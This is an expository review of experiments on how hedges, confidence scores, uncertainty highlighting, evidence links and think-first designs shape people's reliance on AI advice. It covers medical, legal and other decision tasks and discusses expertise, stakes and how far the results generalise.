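In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers, with links, from a search engine built on a language model. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

One group saw the answers unchanged. For two others, the researchers began half of the answers with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). They chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was wrong. A fourth group saw no answers.

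| What participants saw | Same answer as the model | Correct | Confidence in the model's answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| No answers from the model | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

The first-person hedges lowered participants' agreement with the model and confidence in it, and raised accuracy by 9 percentage points. The general hedges moved all three measures in the same directions, but by less, and the differences could be due to chance. Participants' average confidence in their own final answers was about the same in every group (4.2 to 4.3).

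The gain in accuracy probably came from what people did after reading the hedge. The hedges were random, so they couldn't show which answers were wrong, and rejecting more answers at random doesn't help when half of them are wrong. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. They also relied on the model's answer less often when it was hedged (57% compared with 73%).

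The same hedges could reduce people's accuracy with a better model. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy from 43.6 to 52.0% when the model was wrong and lowered it from 92.2 to 89.2% when it was right. At those rates, hedges placed at random would reduce accuracy once the model was right more than about 74% of the time, or about 57% for the general hedges. These break-even points are rough because they are based on an exploratory analysis. People in the first-person group also said they were less willing to use the system again.

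Small changes in how a model words its uncertainty can greatly affect how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". Reliance differed by 16 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", which a designer might treat as synonyms.

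A general warning about language models seems less useful than a hedge on a particular answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of using language models for health information lowered people's trust, but not their confidence in deciding when to rely on the models. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives a model 2 points out of 5 for a generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor". For full marks, the model has to explain where the uncertainty comes from and, where relevant, suggest a proportionate step to reduce it. For Patient C, that would mean naming the blood test and recommending a repeat.

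### Hedges on the wrong answers

Poelitz and colleagues tested how much it matters which answers are hedged. They showed 210 people recorded puzzle moves from the point of view of the person giving instructions, who normally can't see the model's board. Participants said whether they would accept each move, but their choices had no effect on the puzzle. About 36% of the moves were right.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
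|---|---|---|
| Model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the model's stated uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

People who saw only the original message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. People who saw well-placed hedges did nearly as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers placed those hedges by looking up which moves were wrong, which no real program could do.

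Most of the benefit disappeared when the hedges were placed using the model's own uncertainty. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging moves at random would have done almost as well. People accepted 49% of the right moves that carried a hedge, compared with 87% when the same moves had only a description. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that had no hedge (62%, compared with 56%). That rise may be due to chance, or people may have taken the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

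The plain description needed no estimate of uncertainty, but it reduced people's acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points because they could compare the piece with the one they had asked for.

### Marks on words, steps and whole answers

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared uncertainty marks at three levels of detail. Its 192 participants, 48 in each of four groups, answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from a language model, half of them wrong, and could open links or search the web before deciding.

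One group saw no uncertainty display. A second saw a bar with the model's own percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red, darker where the word's probability was lower.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
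|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Marking words raised overall agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. For the same person and question, the odds of agreeing were about 1.6 times as high. The other two displays didn't detectably change agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers by 0.23 standard deviations for the whole-answer score and 0.40 for the reasoning steps. None of the displays detectably changed accuracy.

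The word marks seem to have made people accept both right and wrong answers more often, by about 6 percentage points each. With half the answers wrong, the gain from accepting more right answers is cancelled by the loss from accepting more wrong ones. If the model were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, their accuracy would be about 84% with the word marks and 79% without them. So the marks might help with a good model by making people accept more of its answers, without helping them find errors.

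Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks on words provide "local reassurance". Most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict, so most of the text has little or no red behind it, and a reader may take this as a sign that the text is true. Some participants used the marks to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because each level also used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different kind of picture. The researchers reasonably argue that this reflects real systems, but a different diagram might have had a different effect. The estimates were also often overconfident, as such estimates tend to be. With three displays and ten measures per question, chance alone would produce one or two differences at the 5% level. The rise in agreement only just reached that level,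 so it needs to be replicated.

### A display in place of a check

The diagram of reasoning steps also reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty display. They searched the web for 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2%. They also said more often that they had based their answer on the model (74.3%, compared with 67.5%). Twelve people in this group gave reasons for not checking, compared with five who saw the whole-answer score and four who saw the word marks. One wrote that the tool already summarised "all key information".

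Villavicencio and colleagues think that people treated the diagram as a check on the answer. But the same model wrote both the answer and the arguments, so if it gets a drug interaction wrong, its arguments may well repeat the mistake, with a reassuring percentage beside it. A web page or a colleague can also be wrong, but is less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

The experiment shows the change in behaviour, but no harm from it. People with the diagram accepted wrong answers about as often as people without it. They searched the web for 33.9% of questions when the model was wrong and 15.7% when it was right, so the searches they skipped may have been mostly ones they didn't need. The paper's figures for links are inconsistent, so they can't settle this. The questions were so hard that checking often failed. One participant who reported verifying everything carefully felt very confident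 but got half the answers right.

Kim and colleagues' results show more clearly that people can make more mistakes when they check less. People who saw no answers from the model said they had searched the internet for 93% of questions, compared with 19% for people who saw answers without hedges. When the model was wrong, the first group got 65% right and the second only 33%. When the model was right, the second group did better (88%, compared with 78%). With a model that was right 90% of the time, people who saw its answers would therefore do better overall, at about 83% compared with 77%, but they would still make about twice as many mistakes on the questions it got wrong.

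A hypothetical example shows how many errors a detailed diagram would have to expose to make up for fewer checks. Suppose 20 of 100 answers from a hospital's model are wrong, and a doctor who checks a wrong answer catches the error half the time. If doctors check 56% of answers, right and wrong alike, they catch 5.6 errors. If the diagram reduces checking to 32%, they catch 3.2. To match the original 5.6, the diagram has to expose at least 2.4 of the 13.6 wrong answers that nobody checks, or about one in six. If the diagram instead led doctors to check fewer right answers but as many wrong ones, they would catch as many errors as before and save time.

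One way to reduce over-reliance is to show people evidence and let them judge the answer themselves. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people judged whether sentences written by a model were true. Showing them the model's verdict and confidence score caused over-reliance, while showing only search results and selected evidence avoided it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that explanations written by a model made people rely on its answers more and miss more of its errors. Passages retrieved from the source document were a better compromise between speed and accuracy, although the whole document may be better for complicated questions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources were associated with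 less over-reliance.

A display of certainty doesn't always stop people from reading the evidence. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants saw the model's verdict and certainty, and some also saw an explanation. 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Each claim came with just two passages, and reading them takes much less effort than searching the web.

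Evidence can also reassure people who don't read it closely. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites earlier work that found errors in about one in six answers from legal research tools that retrieve real documents. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) warns that a real source may not support the claim attached to it. In one of its examples, someone asks if they have 30 days to appeal the judgment in a federal civil case involving the Department of Veterans Affairs. The federal rule gives 30 days in most civil cases, so a model could write "30" with high probability and link to the right rule. But the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A lawyer who only confirmed that the link worked would miss the 60-day deadline, which is in the rule's next paragraph.

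## Expertise, timing and real stakes

The same display can have different effects depending on what its user believes, when she sees it, how much she knows and how serious a mistake would be. For example, a lawyer who already feels sure that the limit is 30 days will probably skip the rule's next paragraph, while a less certain colleague with the same answer and link may read on.

### The user's own confidence

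A user who compares the model's score with her own confidence needs both to be calibrated. If she is overconfident, she will reject advice she should take, and a better-calibrated model score won't correct this.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to calibrate users' self-confidence instead. In *Are You Really Sure?*, they ran three online experiments with the same kind of income task as Zhang and colleagues.

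In the first study, 94 people judged 20 cases, stated their confidence, saw the model's advice and answered again. The model was right on 15 cases. People with poorly calibrated confidence tended to make more errors of under-reliance (correlation 0.40) and over-reliance (0.34). This doesn't show that poor calibration caused the errors, because someone who is bad at the task may well have both problems. The 50 participants who saw the model's score accepted wrong advice less often than the others but rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy wasn't detectably different.

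In the second experiment, 241 people worked without a model, and three groups used different methods to calibrate their confidence.

- One group named facts that pointed to the opposite answer and explained why they might be wrong.
- Another could bet up to 10 coins on each answer, with 200 coins worth $1.
- The third judged 20 practice cases, learned after each one whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low, and then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

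All three groups were more accurate than a fourth group that used none of these methods, but betting didn't detectably improve calibration. Arguing against their own answers improved people's calibration, but they found it more demanding than the other methods. The fourth group had the worst calibration, yet its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than members of the two better-calibrated groups rated theirs.

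Ma and colleagues suggest that the coins weren't motivating enough. The betting rules may also have been a problem. Participants won their stake if they were right and lost it if they were wrong, so anyone more than 50% sure would do best to bet all 10 coins, whether they were 55% or 95% sure.

In the third experiment, 57 of the 117 participants did the practice session before working with the model. When they disagreed with the model, these 57 more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the model's. They had lower under-reliance and higher final accuracy than the others, but over-reliance didn't detectably differ.

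Much of the gain seems to have come before the advice appeared. People who had done the practice session got 78% right on their own, compared with the model's 75%, and the advice didn't detectably improve their accuracy. Twenty practice cases with answers probably taught them about incomes as well as about their own confidence. Learning about incomes would by itself lower under-reliance, because people can only reject correct advice when their own first answer was wrong. When people and the model disagreed, the practice made no detectable difference to accuracy. A fairer test would give everyone the same practice cases and answers, but show only half the participants how their confidence compared with their accuracy.

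Following the more confident answer also causes some errors. After the practice session, people made fewer errors when the model's right advice had a high score or its wrong advice had a low one, but more when the scores were misleading. In Ma and colleagues' first experiment, 13 of the 20 cases were helpful, and they expect helpful cases to far outnumber misleading ones if the model is calibrated. But they count any score below 75% as low, so a calibrated model that mostly gave scores of about 60% would produce more misleading cases than helpful ones.

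### Thinking before the advice appears

A user who sees the model's advice immediately may never form an opinion of her own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided better if they answered before they saw the model's recommendation, and it tests several ways of making people think first.

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated model identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately, and some of these also saw the model's confidence when it was unsure. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice and explanation. The researchers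 call these three designs cognitive forcing functions.

| Result for the ingredient to remove | No advice | Advice at once | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

The designs that made people think first reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The figures imply that accuracy on meals where the model's advice was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which offset the gain from lower over-reliance. If those rates held, making people think first would reduce overall accuracy when the model was right more than about 80% of the time.

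There was no detectable difference between the effects of answering first, waiting and clicking, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Adding the model's confidence to the explanation didn't detectably help either.

People rated the thinking-first designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted them less (3.72 versus 3.91) and liked them less (3.62 versus 3.78), but the differences in trust and liking could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues still describe a trade-off between how much people like a design and how well they perform with it, because people who trusted and liked their display more did worse when the advice was wrong. That correlation could arise without any trade-off between designs, since a trusting person may accept more wrong advice from any display.

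Among participants who said they enjoyed mental effort, thinking first reduced over-reliance from 77% to 57%, but it also lowered ratings of trust and liking by about 0.3 points each. Among the other participants, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance, and the ratings barely changed. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such designs will widen the gap between the two groups, because people who enjoyed mental effort already did better at the task.

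One suggestion is to use designs that demand more effort from users only where that effort is likely to improve the decision. For instance, a hospital could ask for a doctor's own diagnosis only when the model's confidence score was low. But doctors would soon learn that the request signaled low confidence, so the request would itself become an uncertainty display.

### First answers about skin cancer

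Asking people to answer before they see a model's advice can also commit them to their first answer. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) studied this with 50 people who had no training in diagnosing skin cancer. After learning five warning signs, each participant judged 15 images of skin lesions, three of them cancers, before and after seeing a model's advice. Participants were right 53% of the time before seeing the advice and 67% after, while the model was right on 12 of the 15 images (80%).

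When the advice matched their first answer, people kept that answer in all but 6 of 375 cases. When it didn't, they switched in 200 of 375. The paper's totals show that they switched at the same rate, 53%, whether the advice they disagreed with was right (154 of 289) or wrong (46 of 86), so overall their choice of when to switch was no better than chance.

Different groups saw no score, the model's raw score, a calibrated score or a frequency statement. For a calibrated score of 72%, the statement was that the model would call 72 of 100 similar lesions benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. Only people who saw frequency statements switched to the model's advice more often when its confidence was higher. They still switched to wrong advice in 12 of 21 disagreements, compared with 8 of 18 for people who saw no score.

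The choice of images may explain why following the model's confidence didn't protect participants. Only three pieces of advice were wrong, but in one of them the model labeled a cancer benign with a raw score of 94%. In their first answers, 86% of participants had identified that cancer correctly. Those who relied more on high scores were more likely to give up that correct answer.

The benefit of the frequency statement may not come from its use of frequencies. Its second number is roughly the score multiplied by itself, so scores of 60% and 90% produce 36 and 81 lesions, which makes the difference between them look much larger. In LeClerc's road-salting experiment, where the percentages and frequencies expressed the same chance, the format made little difference.

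The frequency statement did seem to make people less overconfident. When a participant and the model made the same mistake, seeing the advice raised the participant's confidence by 13 points on average if no score was shown, but lowered it by 2.5 points if the frequency statement was shown.

People were also cautious. They first called 59% of the images cancer, although only 20% were. The advice reduced the number of benign lesions they called cancer from 321 to 215, while missed cancers hardly changed (32 before and 34 after). They were less willing to switch if their first answer was "cancer" than if it was "benign".

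Cao and colleagues see this caution as a sign that reliance could be better calibrated. But the caution is reasonable if missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary doctor's visit.

### What expertise changes

Expertise changes how much a user can gain or lose from advice. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and its errors are unrelated to those of either a specialist or a general practitioner.

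| | Specialist | General practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| Right without advice | 90 | 65 |
| Only the model right | 8 | 28 |
| Only the doctor right | 18 | 13 |
| Right after switching in half of all disagreements | 85 | 72.5 |

If both doctors switch to the model's answer in a random half of the cases where they disagree with it, the general practitioner gains 7.5 right answers on average and the specialist loses 5. The specialist needs to be much more selective, and she benefits only if the display helps her find the 8 cases where she should switch.

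*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals. Nine studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts, six found a larger gain for non-experts, and two found a larger gain for experts. These counts give a small experiment as much weight as a large one. The non-experts were also health professionals, often with less experience or training in the specialty, so the review provides little evidence about the public.

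Experts seem to be more selective about following advice in some settings. Of the ten studies that examined how clinicians responded to advice, five found that experts followed it less often than non-experts, and five found no clear difference. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

Experts are less likely to be misled by a model, but it still happens. In Tschandl and Rinner's skin-lesion experiment, faulty probabilities made even the most experienced participants less accurate than they had been unaided. The therapists in Lee and Tok's experiment also became slightly less accurate with either display.

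Only two of the 45 studies tested the effect of showing clinicians how certain the model is. In one, this information improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the model appeared highly certain. Jackson and colleagues suggest they may have relied on it too readily. In the other, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the model was uncertain, perhaps because only the experts knew enough to check them.

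### What a mistake costs in an experiment

In most experiments on uncertainty displays, mistakes have little consequence for participants. The table lists some of the main experiments with members of the public. In one, from *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), participants played customer-service workers and chose replies to emails.

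| Study | Participants | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 72 online | Incomes in a 1994 census | 5 cents per right answer, minus 2 cents per wrong one |
| Bansal and colleagues | 1,626 online | Product reviews and law-school questions | Extra bonus for over 90% accuracy on reviews |
| Fernandes and colleagues | 408 | When to leave for a bus | Coins exchanged for money |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 199 online | Ingredients in meals | $2.50, and $3 for the best in each batch |
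| Ma and colleagues, third experiment | 117 online | Incomes | About $12 an hour, and $1 for over 90% accuracy |
| Cao and colleagues | 50 local people | Skin lesions | $8 gift card, no bonus |
| Markus and colleagues | 104, about half students | Replies to invented emails | Course credit for psychology students |

The rewards were small. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, raising accuracy from 65% to 75% over 40 cases would have earned a participant an extra 28 cents. The form of the reward can also affect reliance. Ma and colleagues paid a bonus only for accuracy above 90%, but following all the advice gave 75%. A participant who wanted the bonus had to reject some of the advice, even if accepting all of it would have given her the best average result.

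Ma and colleagues chose a low-risk task partly so that people's tolerance for risk and concerns about responsibility would matter less. That makes the effect of confidence easier to isolate, but doctors have to deal with both risk and responsibility. The cautious answers in the skin cancer experiment suggest that imagined stakes can influence people, but nobody in that experiment had to explain a missed cancer to a patient.

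The experiments with professionals used more realistic tasks, but their answers didn't decide anyone's care either.

| Study | Participants | Material | Difference from ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lester | 30 pharmacists | Photographs of pills | 24 of 100 bottles were wrong |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 227 radiologists | Chest X-rays | Probabilities entered with a slider |
| Tschandl and Rinner | 302 people, mostly dermatologists or trainees | Images of skin lesions | Seven diagnoses appeared equally often |
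| Solomon and colleagues | 69 physicians | Chest X-rays | One-third of the advice was wrong |
| Lee and Tok | 9 therapists and 20 novices | Videos of stroke patients | 4 of 14 pieces of advice were wrong |

The wider medical research has the same gap. Of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated settings and only two took place in real clinics. In 12 of the 45, the researchers made up the advice. In the 33 studies that had a main performance measure, it was always a measure of the decision, such as accuracy or adherence to guidelines, and never a patient outcome.

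Another problem is that, with a small set of cases, which display appears better can depend on the cases chosen. In the customer-service experiment, a simulated model ranked eight replies to each of ten emails, and some participants saw its scores as decimals while others saw them as traffic lights. The right reply ranked second for two of the emails. For one of these, the top reply scored 0.50 (a yellow light) and the right reply scored 0.24 (a red light). The right reply was chosen by 43 of the 51 participants who saw lights, compared with 51 of the 53 who saw decimals. For the other email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, both shown as yellow lights, and 45 of 51 participants with lights chose the right reply, compared with 35 of 53 with decimals.

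### From volunteers to professionals

The best argument that results from volunteers carry over to professionals is that professionals use mental shortcuts too. Buçinca and colleagues cite research showing that experts have the same biases even in critical decisions, and are fairly confident that their own findings will generalise. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, wrong advice often made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, which gives this some support. Some mistakes also come from how people combine evidence. For example, knowing about lungs doesn't stop a radiologist from counting the same X-ray twice as evidence.

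A volunteer who learned the warning signs of skin cancer ten minutes ago has little reason to trust her own judgment over a model's. A dermatologist can examine the patient, remembers similar cases, may use the same program for years and is accountable for the result. Cao and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to practising physicians or to longer use.

Reports from real hospitals suggest that the main problem there may be too little reliance on models rather than too much. Jackson and colleagues cite deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes didn't change. If clinicians do rely on models too little, a display that made volunteers more sceptical might make the problem worse. But unchanged outcomes don't show that the clinicians were wrong to reject the advice, which may have been no better than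 their own judgement.

Neither argument is decisive for every kind of result. A display leaves out the same information whoever reads it, so neither a professor nor a student could tell Patients A and B apart from a score of 60% alone. The ways people misread a display probably carry over in part. The rates are the least likely to carry over, because they depend on how accurate the users are, how often the advice is wrong and how serious each mistake is. A hospital could measure these rates by testing its own doctors on past cases with known outcomes, though the doctors would know that no patient was waiting.

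Trials that measure patient outcomes are difficult partly because they need so many patients. Suppose a new display corrects a wrong decision for one patient in 50, and one in ten of those corrections prevents a bad outcome. If 10% of patients would otherwise have a bad outcome, the rate falls to 9.8%. A trial would need about 350,000 patients in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. If the trial instead measured the share of decisions that were right, and the display raised it from 80% to 82%, about 6,000 patients in each group would be enough. Both figures are for independent patients, so a trial in which each doctor saw many patients would need more.
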